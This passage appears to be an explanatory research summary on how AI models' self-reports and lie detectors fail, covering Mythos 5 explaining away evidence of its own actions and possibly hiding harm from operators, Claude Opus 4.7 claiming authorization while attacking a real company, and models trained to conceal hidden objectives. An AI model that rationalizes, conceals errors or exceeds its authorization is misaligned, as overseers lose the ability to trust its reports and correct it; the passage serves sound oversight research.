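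Mythos 5's run is mostly consistent with bias from having acted, since separate instances recognized the evidence that the original instance had explained away. A new conversation is again the natural remedy, but it should leave out the original instance's account of why its actions were acceptable. Adding evidence to the original conversation may not help, because the model can explain that away too.

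More specific questions may help when a fresh review is impractical. Claude Opus 4.7 had identified the company it was attacking as real, but when asked whether it had authorization, it answered yes 75% of the time. When asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's systems, it answered every time that its actions were not permitted. However, the more specific wording also suggests the expected answer. Without the same test on a target that the model was allowed to attack, it is hard to tell whether the wording improved the model's judgment or just made it more likely to deny having authorization.

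Training can also reduce the bias. Some training tasks reward a model for accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle makes success impossible, and Anthropic had removed some of these from Mythos 5's training. A version trained with a wider set of them scored about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for Mythos 5.

The Mythos 5 run also shows weak signs that the model may have been hiding errors. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to ordinary follow-up questions, but in 27% when the question described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read. When it admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence of the actions, and inconsistent answers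 can also come from confusion, so these results don't establish that the model was lying.

Because confessions are rewarded separately, a model doesn't lose the reward for its answer by admitting misconduct. But a model with a goal of its own could still have a reason to hide misconduct, since in ordinary use an admission may lead people to stop the task or retrain the model.

Training can lead models to admit hidden objectives even under pressure to conceal them. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to report on themselves, then gave them hidden harmful objectives and questioned them. The models' answers revealed which ones had such an objective with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Without the training, the models lied and the score was 0. But these models received their objectives as instructions, so the result may not extend to a goal that a model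 acquired in training and learned to protect.

*Did you lie?* (2026) tested four lie detectors, some of which read a model's internal activity, on 31 open models. When prompts instructed the models to lie, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. But the detectors transferred poorly to 13 models that the researchers had trained to lie and whose chains of thought confirmed that they knew the truth. A self-report or lie detector that works on prompted lies therefore needs a separate test on models that have learned to conceal something. Until it passes, the overseer needs evidence that the model can't influence, such as a network log stored outside its reach.
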